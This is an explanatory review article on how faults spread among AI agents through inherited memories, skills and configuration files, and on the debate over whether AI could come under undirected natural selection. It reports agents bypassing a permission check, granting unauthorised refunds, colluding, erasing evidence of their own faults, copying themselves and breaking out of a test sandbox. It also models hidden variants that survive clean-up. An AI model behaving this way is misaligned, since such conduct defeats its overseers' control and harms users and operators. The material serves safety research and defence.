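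Because the data may look clean, the *Nature* version of the owl study recommends that safety evaluations examine where models and their training data came from. A developer could use records of this ancestry to identify which models to suspect, but not which traits to look for. The penalty on drift is similarly limited, because the developer must name a trait before steering training away from it.

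Amjith and colleagues developed a test that works without the training data or a prior guess about the trait. It takes the changes that fine-tuning made to a student's weights and ranks 12,688 English words by how strongly the changes point towards each. For 30 students whose teachers expressed love for an animal or a colour, the right word came first 24 times and was always in the top ten. The scores also separated students with a trait from students of neutral teachers almost perfectly. But the test requires the original model for comparison, and these were simple traits that a single word could name. When the teacher expressed hatred of its animal or colour, the standard version of the test never put that word in the top ten. For a student of a teacher that expressed hatred of owls, "coward" came first, which might alert an auditor to a problem but wouldn't show that it involved owls.

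## How do instructions that agents write for themselves reach later agents?

A trait that spreads through training data ends up in the student's weights. Agents can also influence one another without any training, because many now keep a store of lessons, tools or settings between tasks. Later agents can read and follow whatever an earlier agent adds to the store.

### The path of a note

Suppose that a company runs a customer-service agent with a memory. A note might pass from one agent to the next like this:

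1. The agent finishes a task. A customer demanded a refund that the rules didn't allow, the agent gave it anyway, and the customer left a top rating.
2. The agent writes a lesson: "Offering a refund early leads to high ratings."
3. The scaffold stores the lesson. Here it is a memory entry, but it could also be a skill, which is usually a piece of code, or a line in a configuration file that loads at the start of every session.
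4. Another customer complains about a late parcel. The scaffold looks for the stored entries closest in meaning to the complaint and puts them in the context of the agent handling it.
5. That agent treats the lesson as guidance, offers a refund, gets another top rating, and writes its own version of the lesson.

The second agent may be the same model in a new session or a different model that uses the same store. Either way, all three of Lewontin's conditions can hold: the rewritten lessons vary, some get retrieved and copied more than others, and the copies resemble the originals.

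The inheritance is Lamarckian because agents pass on what they learned while working. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists "Lamarckian propagation" among seven effects that amplify security faults in agents that modify themselves. Starting a new session clears a fault in an ordinary agent, but an agent that has written the fault into its memory may start the next session with it.

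Such notes are easy to miss. The model's weights don't change, so a safety test of the model without its memory gives the same result as before. A single note usually looks harmless, and the lesson about refunds might even be true. Rewriting also tends to remove any trace of where a note came from. The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that bypasses a permission check to complete a repair, then stores the workaround as a general repair skill. Later agents can use the skill without seeing the circumstances in which it arose.

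Retrieval may make this worse by favouring vaguer lessons. "Offer a refund early" matches more complaints than "refund customers whose parcel was lost", so it will presumably be retrieved more often and have more chances to be copied, although it has lost the condition that made it sensible.

### When a note spreads and when it dies out

Epidemiologists describe a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of people that each case infects. A stored note has one too:

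R = tasks that retrieve the note × share of those tasks that leave a new copy

Suppose that five later tasks retrieve each note. If 30% of those tasks end with the agent writing a new version, each note leaves 5 × 0.30 = 1.5 copies, so the note can spread. If only 15% do, each note leaves 0.75 copies and the line dies out. Starting from 100 notes, and counting only the newest copies, the expected numbers are:

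| Generation | 30% copied (R = 1.5) | 15% copied (R = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 75 |
| 2 | 225 | 56 |
| 3 | 338 | 42 |
| 5 | 759 | 24 |
| 10 | 5,767 | 6 |

Because these are averages, a line that starts from one note can still die out by chance. If each note has five independent 30% chances of being passed on, R is 1.5, and the probability that the line dies out is about 32%.

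Growth can't continue at this rate for long, because a scaffold usually retrieves only a few entries per task. Once the store contains many versions of the same lesson, they share those few places, and each version is retrieved fewer than five times. A note can also do harm without spreading. For example, a line in a configuration file that is never copied has an R of zero, but it still affects every task because every session loads it.

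### Four ways for an agent to go wrong by itself

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, later presented at ICLR 2026, use the word "misevolution" for cases where an agent's efforts to improve itself make it less safe. They studied four routes, in most cases without anyone tampering with the agent:

| Route | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights, through training on tasks that the model made up | Every model tested became less safe |
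| Memory | A set of strategies drawn from past programming tasks | Refusals of harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Tools | A store of tools that the agent wrote and reused | On average, 65.5% of later sensitive tasks ended unsafely |
| Workflow | The sequence of model calls used to write code | Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

The memory experiment used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent worked through the problems in SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful software, first without these strategies and then with them in its context. With the strategies, the agent refused less often and complied successfully in 20.6% of cases, up from 0.6%. The memory came from ordinary programming work and nobody had attacked it, although the measure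 is called the "attack success rate".

It isn't clear what in the memory weakened the agent's refusals. The agent without strategies received no other text in their place, so the cause could be the strategies themselves or the presence of any long text about solving programming problems. Giving the agent an equally long but unrelated text would help distinguish these explanations.

The workflow result has a clearer explanation. An automated search had selected a workflow that generates three answers and has the model combine or choose between them. The last step favoured detailed answers, and when the request was for harmful code, a detailed answer was often more harmful than a vague one.

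### The refund that changed a policy

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave agents records of past actions and the feedback on them, then asked them to handle a new request. The 40 cases came from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one, the record showed that reassuring patients had gone well, and an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to someone who had been shot by suggesting deep breathing. Across seven models, the agents acted against the interests of the user or the company in an average of 71.8% of cases when they had the records, and in none when they didn't.

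The researchers wrote these records themselves, so the experiment shows how models respond to a misleading history but not how often agents would produce one. To study that, they simulated 100 rounds of a customer-service agent that built up its own memory. Every ten rounds, they gave it the same kind of test, with ten requests. The agent's safety remained stable until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then associated refunds with good ratings.

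A safety test at round 50 would therefore have given no warning. By contrast, when Shao and colleagues tracked models that trained on their own tasks, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. The explanation for the collapse is plausible, but it is based on reading the logs. Deleting the record of that one refund and repeating the test would show whether the record caused the collapse.

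### The same test on newer models

Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Shao and several colleagues work, repeated the memory test on 11 newer models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never gave an unsafe response, with or without a memory. The other ten models all became less safe with one. The table shows their average share of unsafe responses, including the results when the researchers added a warning about the memory to the prompt:

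| Scenario | No memory | With memory | With memory and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 53% | 89% | 59% |
| Customer service | 1% | 98% | 88% |
| Medicine | 0% | 70% | 61% |
| Finance | 1% | 35% | 26% |

A newer or more capable model is therefore not necessarily safer in this respect. GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 100% in customer service but stayed at 0% in finance. Claude's result shows that a model can read such a history without following it, but the report doesn't explain why Claude differed.

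Each scenario had about ten cases, so one changed answer moves a model's score by about ten points. The sales results are also puzzling, because Shao and colleagues found no unsafe responses in any scenario when models had no memory, while most of the newer models gave unsafe responses to about half the sales cases before they had any history. The cases or the standard of judgement may have changed. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was the only judge this time, whereas the earlier study also used a human judge.

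### Tools that work in one place and not in another

A stored tool can cause harm because it contains a fault or because a later agent uses it in the wrong situation. Shao and colleagues gave agents pairs of similar tasks. In each pair, the first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, while the second required more care.

In one example, an agent wrote a tool that removed a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer records. When the agent later used it on medical records, the tool left in patients' ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify someone.

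Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, the rate of unsafe outcomes was 65.5%. Faulty tools accounted for 34.5 percentage points of this. In the remaining 31 points, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, for instance by leaving out a check. A perfect inspection of every new tool would therefore have missed almost half of the unsafe outcomes.

Liu, Yu and colleagues found lower rates of unsafe tool reuse in the newer models, from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reused tools unsafely in 40% of cases despite having handled misleading memories very well, so resistance to one kind of inherited fault evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

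### Learning from rewards and from each other

An agent can pick up a bad habit from a record of rewards even if nobody has written a lesson based on it. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025, revised February 2026), Han, Xiong and colleagues gave models up to five easy maths problems and then tested them on hard ones. The models could solve each problem by reasoning alone, which deducted 0.2 units from their reward, or by using a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one.

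Using the tool adds a penalty of 0.5 units. On an easy problem, it is worth using only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least 0.5/1.2, or 42 percentage points. On a hard problem, an increase of 10 points is enough. Skipping the tool is therefore sensible on easy problems, but carrying that habit over to hard ones is a mistake.

The models did carry this behaviour over from easy problems to hard ones. A version of Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO to use the tool used it on 57.3% of hard problems at first, but on only 17.2% after seeing five easy ones. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%, while the accuracy of the model without that training fell only from 54.8% to 50.3%.

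The trained model's use of the tool fell at every step, and the first drop was the largest, although Han and colleagues describe the decline as a loss of alignment at a tipping point. Failing to use a helpful tool is also mainly a performance problem, so the experiment is weak evidence that safety rules would erode in the same way.

Their group experiments are closer to a real tipping point. Eight agents decided at the same time whether to collude, and everyone saw the results before the next round. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if at least four agents colluded and shrank by 20% if fewer did. Agents that didn't collude kept the same capital.

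If p is the chance that enough others join in, colluding multiplies an agent's capital by an average of

1.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 + 0.4p

This is greater than 1 whenever p is above one half. One successful round can therefore make collusion look like the better choice for everybody. In one game, five of the eight agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third, although training had taught them not to. Collusion generally spread when it needed only two or four participants. When it needed six or eight, early attempts usually failed and collusion nearly died out, like a note with an R below 1.

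The agents may not have understood that they were doing anything wrong. In that game, "colluding" meant sharing information, and some agents described keeping it to themselves only as the safest choice. The history was also stored only in their context, so it would disappear at the end of the game unless the scaffold saved it.

Han and colleagues conclude that current training methods offer limited protection, but training worked better in one of their experiments. In a bargaining game, each agent had to push a number up or down according to its role. Over six rounds, untrained models increasingly acted against their roles. A model trained on examples of good and bad behaviour continued to follow its role most of the time.

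### When somebody plants the fault

None of the failures so far needed an attacker. Deliberate attacks use the same path, but their results should be considered separately because they show what an attacker could achieve rather than what agents do by themselves.

Agents often take tools from public code collections and are poor at noticing harmful code hidden there. In tests by Shao and colleagues, the best of six models refused only 7.3% of such tools. In newer tests by Liu, Yu and colleagues, 11 models accepted between 82% and 95% of them. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *EVOMAL* that, with three of six models, harmful skills stayed in the agents' libraries after the originals had been removed.

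Self-written instructions can also make agents harder to attack. Liu, Yu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and comment. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that keeps an agent's core instructions in a file called SOUL, which the agent can edit. The researchers gave the file that one agent had rewritten to four models and tested each with 30 attempts to slip it unauthorised instructions. These attempts succeeded less often against every model when it had the rewritten file. The largest fall was from 53% to 33%, and the smallest was about 3 percentage points, or one attempt in 30.

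This is a small test of a single file, but it shows that the quality of inherited instructions depends on the experience behind them. Of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook, 34 were about safety, and the researchers think the agents learned caution from them. A forum full of advice on getting high ratings might have made them less cautious.

### Checks on what later agents inherit

The simplest check is to warn an agent when it reads its memory. Shao and colleagues told agents that stored memories were "for reference only" and that they had to make their own decisions. This reduced the coding agent's success at harmful requests from 20.6% to 13.1% and raised its refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. It also reduced unsafe responses to misleading histories from 71.8% to 51.4%. In the newer tests, two models gave unsafe responses to more sales cases with a similar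 warning than without it. Warnings about code from outside worked very well for some models and hardly at all for others. Gemini 3 Pro's acceptance rate for planted code fell from 95% to 3%, while the rate for ByteDance's Seed-OSS stayed at 89%.

A stricter approach is to test each change before keeping it. Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, describe an agent that rewrites its own strategy, skills and playbook, but keeps the new version only if it does no worse than the old one on a separate set of tasks. *Position: Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs* (2026) similarly proposes a "validation gate". For example, if a change in a log file format breaks an agent, the agent should have to show that its repair works before the repair becomes permanent.

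Such a test protects only what it measures. If its score is the average customer rating, the lesson about refunds will pass easily. Gong and colleagues therefore propose measuring whether selection itself favours risky changes:

shift in risk = average risk of the accepted changes − average risk of all the proposed changes

In one example, an agent proposes two changes, which lead to harmful actions 10% and 30% of the time. The average risk is 20%, so always accepting the second change raises the risk 10 percentage points above that average. This increase is the covariance term of the Price equation, with risk as the trait. To calculate it, developers need to keep and test the rejected changes too, which takes more resources.

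An imperfect test can still stop a note from spreading. If the test catches a share c of the new copies, the reproduction number falls from R to R(1 − c). A note with an R of 1.5 will therefore die out if the test catches more than a third of its copies. A search for the highest score needs a much stricter test, because a single hack that gets through can win. But the calculation assumes that the test is equally likely to catch every version of the note. If some wordings always pass, those versions will survive and multiply.

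Testing a sound tool when an agent stores it also can't show whether a later agent will misuse it. Shao and colleagues therefore suggest scanning each tool when it is stored and having a model check it again before each reuse in a new context. They haven't tested this proposal, and the second check would add a model call to each reuse.

If a fault gets through anyway, developers need to know where it came from and where it spread. Gong and colleagues recommend linking every accepted change to its source, the tests it passed, whoever approved it, and everything later derived from it. Such records helped Zhang and colleagues discover how one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents had removed the evidence of its faults. These records are harder to keep when an agent can store information in many places. OpenClaw agents saved what they learned on Moltbook in six forms, including SOUL, logs, program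 code and skill files. Even complete records show only how a fault could have spread, because two agents may have developed the same fault independently from similar tasks.

Deleting the original note may achieve little. With an R of 1.5, one note has on average 1.5 children, 2.25 grandchildren and 3.4 great-grandchildren, so deleting the original removes only one of about eight versions. Deleting all of its descendants as well would remove the fault, but also any useful skills that agents had built on the note. Gong and colleagues suggest isolating the descendants instead and returning to use those that pass new tests.

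It can be hard to tell whether such a repair has worked, because the fault may return when the agent resumes learning. Gong and colleagues propose planting a known fault in a test system, letting the agent learn from it for a while, and then removing the source. Researchers would test the agent before and after the repair, let it resume learning, and test it again. They would also run a copy that started from the same state but could not write to its memory. Comparing the agent with this copy would show how much of the harm came from what the agent had written down.

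## Could AI systems come under natural selection that no one directs?

People still run the systems described so far, and can delete a bad agent or refuse to release it. Some researchers expect this control to weaken until AI systems spread or die out according to how well they get themselves copied, regardless of what people want. Others think people will keep control of the copying, as farmers control the breeding of cattle, and that wild animals are therefore a poor guide to what AI will become.

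### The argument that selection will favour selfish AI

Hendrycks, who holds that AI systems can meet the three conditions for evolution, expects the most influential AI agents to be selfish. He argues that competition between companies and between countries may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. By selfish, he means that agents act in ways that spread their own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males. The mother is then ready to mate sooner, so a gene for sparing the cubs would leave fewer copies of itself.

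Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to do better, and rivals will copy it. Companies that check every decision fall behind, so people check less and less. Eventually AI systems design their own successors, and the original designers' intentions stop mattering. Hendrycks expects that a few careful developers couldn't prevent this, because less careful ones would outcompete them.

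He defines selfishness very broadly. He says that an AI that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly, and by that standard an obedient product that sells well could be selfish too. His alarming conclusion requires a narrower definition, such as one limited to agents that keep themselves running against their owners' wishes.

### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through the argument. Lewontin's conditions can hold whether the environment or a farmer decides which animals breed, but the evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from selection in the wild. Breeders have often selected dogs for docility by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from mating.

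To explain the difference, Boudry and Friederich use the idea of Darwinian spaces, from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith. It treats evolution as a matter of degree and places each case along several dimensions. These include how faithful the copying is, whether small changes in an organism make small changes in its success, and how far success depends on the organism's own features instead of luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they copy themselves without mutating. Boudry and Friederich add some dimensions on which AI development differs from the clearest cases of natural selection:

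| Dimension | Clearest cases of natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large redesigns |
| Source of traits | A few parents | Predecessors and ideas borrowed from rivals |
| Source of variation | Undirected mutation and recombination | Mostly engineers who can partly predict the effects |
| What decides which variants get copied | The environment | People with a purpose in mind |

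They consider the last row the most important. A population is domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it has regained that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated so far, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Domesticated populations can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

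People can also spread a trait without meaning to, which Darwin called "unconscious selection". Nobody at OpenAI wanted more mentions of goblins in its models' answers, but the company's reward for nerdy answers favoured them. Boudry and Friederich accept that market competition can have results that no company intended, but deny that this makes it blind evolution.

An AI system might also work out what people are selecting for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that only an already selfish agent would want to do this, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They also see no good reason to expect selfishness to build up over generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. But Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to stop reproducing whenever he tested them, even though they had no aims. Testing can therefore produce concealment in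 a population that wasn't hiding anything at first. Ofria had less control over his organisms than developers have over today's models, though, because the organisms copied themselves.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry examine AI systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. They argue that selfish copying in an ecosystem reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs. In Tierra, for example, parasites evolved, and then parasites of those parasites.

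On this view, AI could become dangerous before it matches human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but manipulates the mammals it infects.

Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay on their paper, Boudry points out that people chose the benchmarks used to select which agents reproduce, and that none of the agents copy themselves outside the experiment. By Müller and colleagues' definition, that makes the Darwin Gödel Machine a breeder scenario.

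Models with openly published weights are a harder case because anyone can copy and modify them. Müller and colleagues argue that with so many people selecting, often for virality or for getting past filters, the process looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, where thousands of people bred crops and dogs with no central plan. He thinks people's varied preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in the same dangerous direction. However, this variety doesn't help against a trait that almost every user rewards, such as merely appearing useful, which Hendrycks mentions.

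### How control can select for escape

Müller and colleagues also warn that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

Suppose that a million copies of an agent are running on stolen servers, along with 100 copies of a variant that is better at hiding. Every week, a clean-up deletes 90% of the ordinary copies and 40% of the hidden ones. Each survivor then makes four more copies of itself, so ordinary copies halve in number every week and hidden ones triple. The numbers are invented:

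| Week | Ordinary | Hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,100 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 900 | 250,900 |
| 4 | 62,500 | 8,100 | 70,600 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 72,900 | 88,525 |
| 8 | 3,906 | 656,100 | 660,006 |

After four weeks the clean-up seems to have removed 93% of the problem, but by then the hidden variant is spreading fast. Without the clean-up, both kinds would have grown at the same rate, and the hidden variant would still make up one copy in ten thousand.

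As with agents' stored notes, the clean-up doesn't have to be perfect. The hidden copies would die out if it deleted more than 80% of them each week, just as people eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone. But the longer a population lasts, the more chances it has to produce a variant that spreads faster than the clean-up can delete it. AI systems might not have to wait for a lucky mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares them to bacteria that pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria, because a language model could predict what it needs to survive and find code that provides it.

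### Breeding for intelligence

Farmers bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that thousands of years of breeding have made livestock easier to control. Developers, however, select AI systems for cognitive ability, and Müller and colleagues argue that this closes the gap in intelligence that human control depends on.

Boudry answers that chess programs became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He says more ability doesn't bring a desire to dominate unless somebody programs it in or thousands of generations of blind selection produce it.

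Chess is a weak comparison because skill at chess is of no use for anything else. An agent that can write code and manage servers already has many of the skills it would need to copy itself to a new machine. Boudry's point about motive is stronger, because an agent that is able to escape may not try to.

### Can models copy themselves?

In 2025, Sid Black and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the abilities a model would need to copy itself, using controlled environments. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of a secured system, starting the copy on another machine, and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine when only the hardest versions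 of the tasks counted. The models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

If the attempts are independent, a model with a 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts has only about a 7% chance on each, and outside a test the failures might alert somebody. In December 2025, the institute reported that two newer models succeeded in more than 60% of its self-replication tests. It had not seen any model try to copy itself spontaneously, and it thought an attempt would be unlikely to succeed in the real world.

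In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite two other studies as evidence that the threat is near. Xudong Pan and colleagues (2025) found that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves, sometimes without an explicit instruction to do so. Air and colleagues (2026) showed that models could make unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers.

Müller and colleagues acknowledge that self-copying is not yet evolution. Exact copies of a model's weights do not vary, so a spreading model could be only a marginal case of Darwinian evolution, like most computer viruses. The prompts, memories and code that agents rewrite could supply the heritable differences that selection needs, but none of these studies shows a population of agents that sustained itself and changed over many generations.

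Agents can also escape control without any evolution. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A commenter on one of Boudry's essays called this functional self-preservation and replication. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The incident is strong evidence that sandboxes can fail, but it would be evidence of natural selection only if some variants had spread more than others and passed on the traits that helped them.

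### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, which the journal published in July 2026 with a reply from Müller and colleagues. One disagreement is about whether a model has anything to gain from deceiving people. In *What Does AI Want?*, a later essay on the exchange, Boudry compares a model with a moth that has deceptive wing markings. The moth doesn't know what the markings do, but the genes for them become more common when the deception works. Boudry says that a deployed language model gains nothing comparable, since its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He thinks a model that appears to deceive is only continuing a text as the people who wrote its training data might have done.

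Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives an AI system leverage over people, however the deception arose. The system could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to make copies of itself that vary.

Boudry is right that a model gains nothing from fooling one user, but he overstates the point when it comes to successive models. If overconfident answers get better ratings, developers may train the next model on more of them. Overconfidence is then passed on because it succeeds, as the moth's genes are. Developers also try to train out any deception they notice, so the deception that spreads this way is mostly deception they haven't noticed.

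They also disagree about whether it is enough to judge AI systems by their behaviour. Müller and colleagues say that people will have to do so as systems become more complex, but that behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry agrees that relying on behaviour carries some risk, but says breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics.

His comparison with dogs is weakened by the scale at which AI models are used. Suppose that a model fails badly once in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong, but a model that handles a million tasks a day will fail about ten times a day. Every copy of the model also has the same fault, so the danger isn't limited to the people around it, as it is with a single dog.

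### What each side would regulate

Müller and colleagues want immediate regulation and appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious harm. They argue that because some experts fear the collapse of society, policy should address the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that caution can also cause deaths, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more air pollution. He allows that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, so the disagreement is largely about how likely the catastrophe is. Müller and colleagues' rule doesn't help estimate that likelihood, and it could justify almost any restriction.

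Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents. Boudry also wants to prevent the conditions that would let AI systems go feral, but he doesn't think current methods are bringing those conditions closer. Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under central human control that is "absolute and complete", in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They would also treat modified versions of a model as genetic material. Taken literally, their proposal would cover anyone who fine-tunes or merges an open model at home.

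*Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper on robots that reproduce, proposed a similar rule for hardware. Robots would be built only in a central facility that could count them, test them and shut down production. Such a rule would be much harder to enforce for software, which can be produced without a factory.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a third contribution to the debate in PNAS, argue that regulators first need a way to tell when a system can start a lineage. They would check five things:

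- whether it can start new copies or instances by itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later agents
- whether anything changes them, such as rewriting or fine-tuning
- whether rewards, popularity or survival select among the results
- whether it can reach outside resources, such as cloud servers

A customer-service agent that rewrites its own memory could meet every condition except the first. Rana and Singh would therefore bar agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require developers to record the ancestry of prompts, memories and model merges.

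### If some systems went feral

Boudry expects self-replicating AI systems to escape at some point, through an accident or malice. He thinks the most likely result is a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt down the feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

The comparison with parasites is reassuring only while AI systems need people. A parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies out with them, and an AI system that needs people to run power stations would be in the same position. Hendrycks expects that AI systems will eventually stop depending on people. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that an efficient self-replicator would sooner or later take resources that people need to survive.

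Boudry also takes comfort in the number of generations dangerous drives would take to evolve, which he puts at thousands in one essay and millions in the other. At one generation an hour, a thousand would take six weeks and a million would take 114 years. At one a minute, a million would take less than two years. Nobody knows how long a feral agent would need to find a server and start a working copy, so the number of generations alone is not very reassuring.

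### A joint unit of humans and AI

The debate so far treats people and AI systems as separate populations. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, considers whether they could become a single unit that selection acts on as a whole. Microbes that once lived separately merged in this way to form the complex cell, and their descendants now reproduce together.

AI began as a human product, and a lineage's own products can become independent of it. Some cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils started as one animal's cells and now spread between animals as separate lineages. Rainey thinks that a new lineage could also become part of its host's reproduction, and he describes three ways in which AI might change human evolution:

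- AI systems that don't reproduce, including today's language models, could change the conditions in which people live and so affect which groups do well.
- AI systems that do reproduce could form partnerships with people, as the separate microbes did.
- AI systems could pass from parents to children as a normal part of growing up.

Only the second and third could create a joint unit, because such a unit requires the human and the AI to be inherited together. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that joint inheritance would take little more than copying the algorithms on the parents' devices to their children's. If some families' assistants helped them have more surviving children, selection would favour the combination of family and assistant, even if nobody had planned it.

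If every family used the same company's model, however, the combinations would differ only in the people, and selection would have no differences between assistants to act on. For selection to shape the assistants, a child's assistant would have to resemble the parents' assistant more than it resembled other children's, perhaps because it kept the family's stored memories. The process would also take human generations, while companies replace their models within months.

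### Observations that would change minds

Whether AI systems come under undirected selection depends on several questions that researchers can at least partly test:

| Question | Evidence for Müller and colleagues' view | Evidence for Boudry's view |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which systems get copied? | Agents pay for or steal computing power and start successors that nobody approved | Agents become more independent, but people still approve every lasting copy |
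| Does breeding for ability weaken control? | Agents selected only for coding skill resist shutdown more often in later generations | Their skill rises and their resistance doesn't |
| Does testing breed concealment? | Later generations pass more safety tests but behave no better elsewhere | Behaviour improves equally inside and outside the tests |
| Can defenders keep up? | Escaped agents become harder to remove after each clean-up | Clean-ups remove them, and they don't return |

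Researchers could study the second and third questions now, in a sandbox. They could run a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine several times, selecting only for coding skill, and give every generation a shutdown test that has no effect on which agents reproduce. In a second set of runs, they would remove any agent that failed the shutdown test and check the survivors with a different test not used for selection. A third set, with parents chosen at random, would show how much the agents change without selection.
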